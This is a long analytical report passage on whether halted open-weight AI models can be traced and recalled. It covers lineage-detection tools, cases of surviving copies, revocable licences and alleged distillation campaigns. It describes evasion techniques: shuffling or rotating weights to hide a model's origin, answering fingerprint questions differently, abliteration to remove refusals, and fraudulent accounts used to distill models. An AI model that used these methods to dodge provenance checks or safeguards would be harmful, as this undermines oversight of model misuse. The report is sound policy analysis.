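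Downloads are also concentrated among a few groups. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received more than 22% of downloads. If those three agreed to take a halted model down, many people would lose their usual source of new copies, though nobody would lose a copy they already had.

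### What the trees miss

If a company fine-tunes a downloaded model and uses it only internally, the derivative never appears in these data because the company doesn't upload it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts only models that were still public when the researchers collected their data, so a removed model's past downloads drop out of the count even though copies may still be in use. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which models in a set descend from which others, but assumes that the set includes every intermediate model.

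According to a measurement cited by Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, over 60% of models on the platform document no parent. Some of these have none, and others are probably test uploads that nobody uses. But a developer who has broken a licence, or who claims to have trained a model from scratch, has a reason to leave the parent field blank. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, also consider the opposite fraud, in which someone falsely claims that a well-regarded model descends from theirs.

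The tree does not link distilled students to their teachers. A student trained from random weights looks like a new base model, and one that started from an open-weight model appears as that model's child.

### Recognising a descendant by its weights

A fine-tune with an undeclared parent still contains most of the parent's numbers. *modelDNA* is a free tool that looks for them. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the procedure as follows:

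1. The program downloads a sample of the suspect's weights, 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters. From each weight matrix it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. It takes them from the same positions in every model whose matrices have the same shape, so it can compare two models number by number.
2. It computes four kinds of measurement: how widely the weights are spread in each layer, the values of some smaller vectors in the model, the direction of the sampled weights, and the largest singular values of some matrices (numbers that stay the same if someone shuffles or rotates the matrix).
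3. It compares these with the same measurements for 37 base models.
4. A statistical model turns the similarities into a probability of descent. The program reports a match at 0.90 or above and returns "unresolved" between 0.50 and 0.90.

The direction comparison computes the cosine between two models' lists of weights, x and y. The cosine, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), is 1 if the lists point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning adds a change 5% as large as the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the cosine between parent and child is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. Even a change half the size of the original weights would leave it at 0.89. Two models that started from different random weights have a cosine near 0, however similar their abilities. In one check, a heavily compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model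 of the same shape.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent, and it picked the right parent for all 13. They also scored 107 unrelated pairs, and none reached the threshold. The highest unrelated pair scored 0.66, while the lowest true match scored 0.94. Even models with a great deal of further training, such as CodeLlama and a coding version of Qwen2.5, scored 0.98 or higher.

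Structural changes make a model's parent harder to identify. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which was built by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It also abstained on a copy in a packed 4-bit format, though it ranked the true parent first. Someone can hide a model's origin by shuffling or rotating its matrices, which defeats every measurement except the singular values. Bin Adil and Aamir also cite published attacks on fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

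Merged models are fairly easy to trace. Common merging methods produce something close to a weighted average of the parents, so a regression of the merged model's sampled weights on the parents' can estimate each parent's share. Monarch-7B's maker had published its recipe as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 of three models, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool a merged model's grandparents without its actual parent, it assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44.

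Distillation is outside the method's reach, because the student shares no weights with its teacher.

Similarity also can't show which of two related models came first. That matters when the halted model is itself a fine-tune, as most chat models are, because the list should then include its children but not its siblings. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) determine the order by comparing both models with a third from the same family. If the weights of two fine-tunes moved equally far from their parent's in unrelated directions, the paths from the parent to the two children form a right angle, with a cosine of 0. From either child, the paths to the parent and the sibling form a 45-degree angle, with a cosine of 0.71. So when the angle is measured from each of two related models, the one with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

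With a single third model for comparison, this rule identified the parent in 95.3% of cases across 16 families of language models, and averaging over every available relative raised that to 99.4%. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each type of pair) of 82.4%. When two descendants of the same root were merged, the method still placed the merged model below the root in at least 95% of tests, though it cannot identify which models were merged. Li and colleagues treated the parents declared on Hugging Face as the correct answers, and they did not test deliberate tampering.

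### Recognising a descendant by its answers

Outsiders cannot see the weights of a model offered only through an API, but they can ask it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses a model's wrong answers to trace its lineage. An unusual mistake shared by two models is better evidence that they are related than a shared right answer, because good models tend to agree on right answers anyway. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which text was copied from which.

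The tester, who has full access to the original, first asks it a large set of multiple-choice questions, with the options in every rotated order. The tester keeps only the questions where the original gives the same wrong answer in nearly every order and by a wide margin, and where an unrelated model seldom gives that answer. The tester then asks the suspect model these questions, again with the options rotated. The score is the share of the suspect model's replies that match the original's mistakes.

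One illustration compared two models with Qwen2.5-7B on 40 selected multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-tuned version, a true descendant, gave the same answer as the original on 39 questions. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options. On 40 questions picked at random, the descendant matched the original on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. Much of the method's ability to distinguish descendants from unrelated models therefore comes from choosing the questions well.

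Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. At a threshold that would count 1% of unrelated pairs as matches, the method detected 87.8% of related ones. It did better, at 93.5%, on 1,260 pairs in which the suspect models ran under different deployment settings, such as different prompts. The tests assume that the suspect model's provider hasn't tried to evade them. A provider who recognised the questions could have the model answer them differently.

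Output tests could in principle detect a distilled student, because it might pick up its teacher's mistakes. But the 770 pairs cover various changes to a model's weights, so the overall figure does not show how well the method works on students that learned only from text. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) and *Economies of Open Intelligence* both define derived models by further training or quantization of the base, which excludes such students. Developers who suspect distillation therefore rely mainly on signs such as unusual account activity.

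A developer who has kept the training records can also use the order of the training examples as evidence. Language models retain stronger traces of examples from late in training than of earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether a suspected derivative's text correlates with the order of the original's training examples. Because those examples were randomly shuffled, the test's false positive rate has a provable limit.

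### False accusations

In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had compared the spread of the weights in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the accusation. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the correlations for unrelated pairs of models, which range from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Even then, no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

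Settling a dispute over one pair of models is easier than searching all of Hugging Face, where even a low error rate produces many false matches. If 60% of the platform's 2.9 million models in July 2026 documented no parent, that is about 1.7 million models. Suppose 5,000 of them descend from the halted model. At the rates reported for *Stemma*, a search would find about 4,400 of these and wrongly flag about 17,000 others, so roughly four in five flagged models would be false matches.

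Li and colleagues ran an older output test, published by Ivica Nikolic and others in 2025, on 160 true descendants and 2,400 unrelated pairs. It found 146 of the descendants and raised one false alarm. At those rates, the same search would find about 4,600 descendants and wrongly flag about 700 models, so most of the list would be correct. But one false alarm gives only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, and the true rate could be five times as high. Similarly, *modelDNA*'s record of no errors in 107 pairs is consistent with a false-positive rate of nearly 3%.

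A careful search would do better than these numbers. It would first discard models of the wrong type or shape, which would eliminate most of the 1.7 million, and then run a weight test on whatever an output test had flagged. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely ancestors, with a limit on false attributions that the user chooses in advance. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, it covered the right models 96% of the time with sets averaging 2.1 models, but the platform hosts far more than 50 models.

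### Could anyone draw up the list?

The public descendants of a halted open-weight model can be counted and traced if their parent models are declared. Laufer and colleagues' dataset takes up about ten gigabytes, and a program can start from the halted model and follow the links down through every generation. The result would be out of date within days as people uploaded more models, but anyone could run the program again.

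Finding undeclared public descendants would be a large but feasible project. At about two minutes per model, *modelDNA* would take more than six years to check 1.7 million models on one machine, but less than a month on a hundred machines. It would miss models with altered structures, and people would have to review unresolved cases by hand.

The list is incomplete for private copies. If a company offers its fine-tune to the public, anyone who suspects its origin can test its outputs. Proving the origin may require the weights, which Shang and colleagues assume a trusted authority obtains through a legal complaint. If a company uses its fine-tune only internally, outsiders can't query it and probably don't know it exists. The list would also miss student models trained on the original's outputs, unless the developer admitted to the training or an output test detected it.

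An owner or regulator could assemble a long list covering most of the descendants that people openly share. That might well be enough if the purpose of the halt is to stop most people from casually using a model with a serious fault. But people who declare a model's parent are probably also the most likely to take the model down when asked. Someone determined to keep using it could run a private copy, which would not be on the list.

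## Cases in which the original was withdrawn and copies remained

Owners and platforms have withdrawn AI models that other people had already downloaded or knew how to rebuild. These cases bear on the claims that nobody can recall open weights after release and that removing an open-weight model from the main platforms and cloud services makes it unavailable to most people, even if some copies survive.

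NTIA wrote in its 2024 report that a developer who publishes weights cannot rescind access to them and loses sight of what people do with them. Hugging Face could delete the files, but anyone who had downloaded them could still share them, for example over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Mistral, a French AI company, first released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that open-weight models "come with no undo button" and that people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it at little cost.

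NTIA observes that most research on what these models can do uses models that are already public. The evidence that would justify restricting a model may therefore appear only after its release, when the owner may no longer be able to recall it.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that people who want a banned model need either a platform such as Hugging Face to download it from or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it on, and that a US ban can reach all of these. He says the model would go underground, where ordinary companies and users would not want to look for it. He compares this to gun bans, which he says improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. He quotes Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, who argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only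 law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach companies and data centres abroad, and he hopes the US and China will cooperate on this.

Both claims could be true, since the first is about whether any copy survives and the second is about how many people can still use one. But MacCarthy and Peng disagree about how hard it would be for a determined person to get a banned model.

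### Alpaca, March 2023

On 21 March 2023, researchers at Stanford University shut down the public demo of Alpaca, a chatbot they had released about a week earlier. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how they made the chatbot by fine-tuning Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. Making it cost less than $600, and in their preliminary tests it behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The researchers said they ended the demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, and that it had mostly served its purpose.

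According to Gizmodo, Stanford had published Alpaca's training data, the code for generating that data and the code for fine-tuning the model. AI Business' *That Was Fast* confirmed that people could still download the data and the fine-tuning code after the demo ended. Gizmodo's list does not include Alpaca's weights, so anyone who wanted the model had to rebuild it.

LLaMA's weights had leaked by 8 March 2023, according to a news report that NTIA cites. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) records how quickly people got the model running on cheap hardware. On 11 March somebody reported running a compressed copy on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. By 13 March somebody else had LLaMA running on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and on 14 March it was running on an older phone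 at one token per second.

These accounts do not include a count of how many people rebuilt Alpaca. Stanford left its own code online, so it was not trying to recall the model. Closing a service does not remove a model that others can rebuild. Withdrawing a model because its filters are weak can also backfire, because a private rebuild would have no filters unless its maker added some.

### WizardLM-2, April 2024

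On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team called WizardLM released two open-weight models. WizardLM-2 8x22B was a fine-tune of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B with 141 billion parameters, and WizardLM-2 7B was much smaller. Microsoft deleted both from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. WizardLM apologised in a reply to users on Hugging Face, saying it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which was required before release. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the models again. About ten months later, the recent posts on its Hugging Face page included a new research paper but no re-release.

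According to an employee cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must test whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent content, and approve the model before anyone at the company publishes it.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft deleted it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. It concludes that nobody can now remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment. People soon made derivatives from the copies. MaziyarPanahi's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* offered compressed versions, some storing each parameter in as few as two bits. Featherless' *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024) describes a version of the smaller model altered to refuse less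 often. That version appeared in May 2024, and Featherless was still hosting it in June 2026.

WizardLM had promised a third model, with 70 billion parameters, for the following days. Microsoft's withdrawal came before WizardLM had uploaded the weights, so there was nothing to copy.

Usage and download figures give some evidence of how much people used the copies. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies that host models, listed WizardLM-2 8x22B on 16 April 2024, the day after its release. In May 2025, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) showed 26 million tokens of prompts and 2.87 million tokens of replies a day, which comes to about $14 a day at the listed price of $0.48 per million tokens. A year later, OpenRouter still sold access to the model, at $0.62 per million tokens, and ranked it 240th by weekly use. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*,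 the page for one of the re-uploads, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

The model was easy to get for more than two years after Microsoft withdrew it, but few people were using it on the one service with usage figures. The low use was probably due more to newer and better models than to the withdrawal.

OctoAI, one of the companies that kept hosting the model, had it tested by Vijil, a testing company. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, Vijil gave the model 9,900 provocative prompts and used a second model to detect toxic replies. WizardLM-2's average pass rate across nine kinds of prompt was 98.33%, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model it came from. OctoAI also gives an average of 92.93% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions. That figure must be a mistake, because the older model scored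 at least 95.4% in every category, and its scores average 98.5%. WizardLM-2 therefore did about as well on this test as a popular model that had not been withdrawn.

OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result. The test also measured whether the model's replies were offensive, not whether it could help someone carry out a harmful task. Still, nobody has shown that the surviving copies did any specific harm. Microsoft withdrew an untested model, so the case shows how copies spread but offers little evidence of how hard an owner would try to recall a model it knew to be dangerous.

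### A modified GLM-5.3, October 2026

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Someone had stripped out the model's tendency to refuse requests, a process called abliteration, and was advertising the modified version for offensive cyber operations. The original GLM-5.3 stayed public.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that versions similar to the removed model were still on Hugging Face, including others by the same uploader. The company did not answer when asked why it had removed one and left the others. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it is less clear how the policy applies to a model that simply no longer refuses requests. In July, Hugging Face hosted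 more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

Little is known about who used the version that Hugging Face removed, but there is better evidence about what the remaining versions can do. Stokel-Walker cites September tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. As long as the original is public, anyone able to remove those restrictions can replace a modified version that a platform takes down.

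People who make these modified models dispute that the models are dangerous in themselves. The developer of one abliteration tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

### The DeepSeek app in South Korea

According to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*, South Korea's government temporarily pulled the chatbot app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from the country's app stores because the company had allegedly sent users' data to China without their consent.

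DeepSeek also publishes model weights, and removing its app from a store does not affect weights that people have already downloaded. That hardly matters here, because the complaint was about the service. NTIA points out that people who run a model on their own computers do not have to share data with its developer, so a Korean company running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers would not have been sending the data in question. Removing the app dealt with the alleged problem, at least for new users. If the complaint had been that the model helped people write malware, the downloadable weights would have been the greater worry, and removing the app would not have stopped people from using them.

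### How the two claims fare

The WizardLM-2 case supports the claim that weights cannot be recalled. The model's owner withdrew it within hours, much sooner than an owner who learned of a fault through months of research could, but it was still on Hugging Face in 2026.

The WizardLM-2 case is much weaker evidence against MacCarthy. The copies with a traceable history were on Hugging Face and with companies that sell access to models, which are the kinds of business he expects a ban to reach. The licence allowed them to keep offering the model, and no government told them to stop, so we don't know how many people would have kept using it if one had.

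A model's size probably has a large effect on how much its withdrawal matters to users. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger WizardLM-2 takes up about 282 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most of its users would need a hosting company. Compressed to two bits per parameter, it takes up about 35 gigabytes, which an enthusiast's machine could manage, though such heavy compression usually makes a model worse. The smaller WizardLM-2 takes up only about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and removing it from clouds and platforms makes little difference to people who already have a copy.

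The GLM-5.3 case shows that a platform can take a model down but may do so unevenly. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could strip out a model's safeguards, but he distinguishes this from distributing such models to everyone. His view is close to MacCarthy's, and it gives platforms a reason to remove a model even when they can't eliminate it.

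Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a service that offers Hugging Face models over BitTorrent, so that they would remain available if Hugging Face removed them. According to the page, more than 669,000 models are eligible. But a file shared this way stays available only while somebody with a complete copy is online, and in September 2026 each of the service's trending models had between one and nine people sharing it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 765-gigabyte download, had one. If Hugging Face removed that model and that person went offline, it would no longer be available through Pirate Face. The service could attract many more people if platforms began removing popular models, so these numbers may be a poor guide to what would happen after a ban.

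Underground copies also carry a risk for the people who download them. In 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model for finding personal information in text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the uploader copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a program that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. After a model is withdrawn, people can no longer check a copy against the official page and have to trust a stranger's upload. Pirate Face tries to solve this by comparing each file's fingerprint with the one Hugging Face recorded, but this works only for files that were fingerprinted before the removal.

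Download counts can be unreliable. The fake model in the same incident showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, and people suspect that its uploader inflated the number to make the model look trustworthy. Even honest counts are hard to interpret, because someone may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. WizardLM-2's 9,808 monthly downloads show that people or their software were still fetching it. OpenRouter's token counts are better evidence of use, but they cover only one service.

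All four cases are included because something survived the withdrawal. A model that its owner withdrew before anyone copied it would leave little trace and attract little press, much as few people remember the 70-billion-parameter WizardLM-2. The cases therefore show that copies sometimes survive, and how, but not how often.

Removing a model would also hurt some legitimate users. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by AI agents in July 2026, the safety guardrails of leading US models blocked the analysis, according to SAN. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. It later removed a modified version of a newer model from the same family.

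### Licences with a duty to update or stop

When Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, it had no legal right to make others delete their copies, because it had released the models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets people keep, modify and share what they receive. In *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) use the case to argue for a new kind of licence that would let developers modify or revoke its terms after release.

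An earlier kind of licence restricts what people may do with a model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) adapts the Apache licence by adding a list of forbidden uses, which anyone who modifies the model or passes it on must also impose. It also sets out what happens after a breach. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) describes a website that generates such licences, with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. But the developer has to choose the restrictions before release, so if it later discovers a serious fault, people who have followed the terms can keep using the model.

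Gagnon and colleagues would also let the developer require everyone to move to a newer version, accept new restrictions on use or stop using the model. To prevent abuse, the developer could use these rights only in good faith, and only to fix a demonstrable fault, prevent harm to society or avoid legal liability. It would have to treat all similarly placed users alike, so it could not revoke a competitor's licence or start charging for a model it had given away. It would also have to give people time to comply.

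Gagnon and colleagues give the example of a model that analyses body movements to prevent accidents at work. If the developer learned that people were using the model for mass surveillance, it could ban that use for everyone. If the developer found hidden harmful behaviour in the model, it could revoke the licence. In both cases users would have 30 days to comply. That seems reasonable for a company that must change a product used for surveillance, but it seems long for a model that helps people attack computer systems. Gagnon and colleagues would set the period according to how serious the problem is and how hard it is to switch models, since a company that replaces a model has to test and adapt the new one.

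The hardest step is notifying users of a revocation. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge that code-sharing systems like the one Hugging Face uses have no "kill switch". A downloaded copy sends no information back to the developer, and there may be several uploaders between the developer and the user, some of whom have abandoned their projects. Their draft text requires anyone who shares the model to pass on a notice of revocation. They also suggest that users could join a mailing list or that platforms could send notices automatically.

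Such a licence would work best against businesses that operate openly. If Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 under one, it could have told OctoAI and the companies that supply OpenRouter to stop selling access, and any that refused would have been in breach. It would also have had good grounds to ask Hugging Face to delete the re-uploads, because the uploaders would have lost permission to share them. A person running a private copy would have broken the licence too, but Microsoft would probably never have found out.

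Other obstacles would remain even for copies in public view:

- Nobody can add the duty to a model that is already out under Apache 2.0, so it would apply only to future releases.
- A notice may never reach the users of the many derivatives that carry a different licence from their parent.
- *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled agreement on how open-source principles apply to weights at all.
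- Foreign users may ignore the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbids.

Gagnon and colleagues accept that some companies would avoid a model they might later have to remove from their products. They expect this to matter less as companies design software to work with several models. These terms might also lead developers to release models they would otherwise keep private, because they could still limit their liability.

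The duty would probably not apply to distilled models. The draft licence requires users to stop using the "contribution", meaning the material the developer released, and a distilled model contains none of that material. To cover distilled models, the licence would need a separate restriction on training with the original model's outputs.

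## What companies and governments report about competitors trained on a model's outputs

Licence terms on a model's weights do not apply to a competitor that trains only on the model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, instead restrict customers from using those answers to train competing models. Distillation itself is legal and common, as Reuters notes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In 2026, both companies and then three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of covertly distilling American models on a very large scale. The Chinese government rejects the accusation.

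### The companies' counts

By early 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and OpenAI was investigating DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on what American companies had developed. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) describes the memo but gives no count of queries.

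On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and the model's reply. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted examples of Claude writing software and using tools to carry out long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as rewards in training its own model.

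Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own services. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the records behind these findings. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

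In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo promising that the government would counter distillation campaigns by sharing information with companies, helping them develop good defences and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, found these steps underwhelming. He also describes a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers in June, which accused people affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

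Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
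| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The September figure for Alibaba is more than five times the one in the June letter, although the two periods overlap. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the exchanges came after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, which is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Part of the increase may also be earlier traffic that Anthropic traced to Alibaba only after the June letter.

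Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customer requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, people who evaluated Moonshot's model, Kimi, through the company's service during that period may have been seeing Claude's answers.

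### The US advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

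The agencies list which American models each company used. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek updated both models after their first release, so the agencies may mean a later version, though they don't specify one.

The advisory is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The agencies write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Two days later, Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from resellers, in which case Anthropic might not have been able to trace them to Moonshot.

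China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accuses the US of using security agencies to protect a few companies' commercial interests. It also objects to American companies' terms of use, which exclude whole countries. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China Willing' To Hold AI Talks With US Despite Row Over Models*.

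The ministry disputes the facts, but most of its reply defends the practice. According to a US official cited by The Straits Times, Chinese officials similarly told US officials at private meetings in Chengdu in July that distillation was standard. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. A person familiar with the discussions said Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

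The ministry counters that American companies have themselves "extensively distilled Chinese models" and disclosed it in their research reports, but it names no company or report. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a different practice, in which prominent US developers build products on top of Chinese open models. Those developers start from weights that the Chinese companies chose to publish, and they need no one's permission to collect the models' answers.

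There is better evidence that one American company distilled another's models. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. Chinese companies are therefore not the only ones to do this, though that doesn't excuse opening accounts under false identities.

Some of the strongest evidence that Chinese developers train on the output of American models comes from the developers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material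 for smaller Qwen models. These researchers had no reason to invent the practice. But their projects are much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes, and they disclosed their work publicly.

### What an exchange count measures

Anthropic's counts are probably good evidence that large, organised groups queried Claude, but its attribution of those queries to particular companies is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic reports that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Separating these customers takes judgement, and errors could add one company's requests to another's total.

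Even a correct count of exchanges can overstate the number of training examples. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June to Zhipu, most of which cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help with its training infrastructure and research into model design. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude's coding tool for ordinary software development. In these cases the Chinese companies used Claude as a programming assistant, as any paying customer might, and the exchanges may never have appeared in a student model's training data.

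The counts also leave out material collected elsewhere. SenseTime, the sixth company in the September report, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Ordinary customers produced these conversations, so they look like normal traffic to Anthropic.

The volume of outputs also doesn't show how much a student model learned from them. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens of text, so a few billion tokens from Claude or GPT would be a small share of the total. A small share can still matter a great deal, because developers use such data late in training to teach the model to reason or write code. But the millionth answer to a similar question probably teaches much less than one of the first thousand.

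Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in these figures because they lose business to cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it cites the campaigns in its February post to defend them. The restrictions would look ineffective if Chinese companies had caught up through their own ingenuity, but could still be working if those companies had copied American models. Anthropic writes that the rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, but does not measure how much. The ministry has an equally strong interest in concluding that Chinese companies caught up on their own.

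### How much did distillation contribute?

The agencies base their "critical core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those features show that the companies valued the data, but not how good their models would have been without it. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, which they don't estimate.

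A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a figure. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers worried that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

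Even a company whose model appears to have been distilled can be unsure whether it was. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Kimi K3 "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. If Moonshot did have the chips, they would account for some of K3's quality, leaving less to attribute to distillation.

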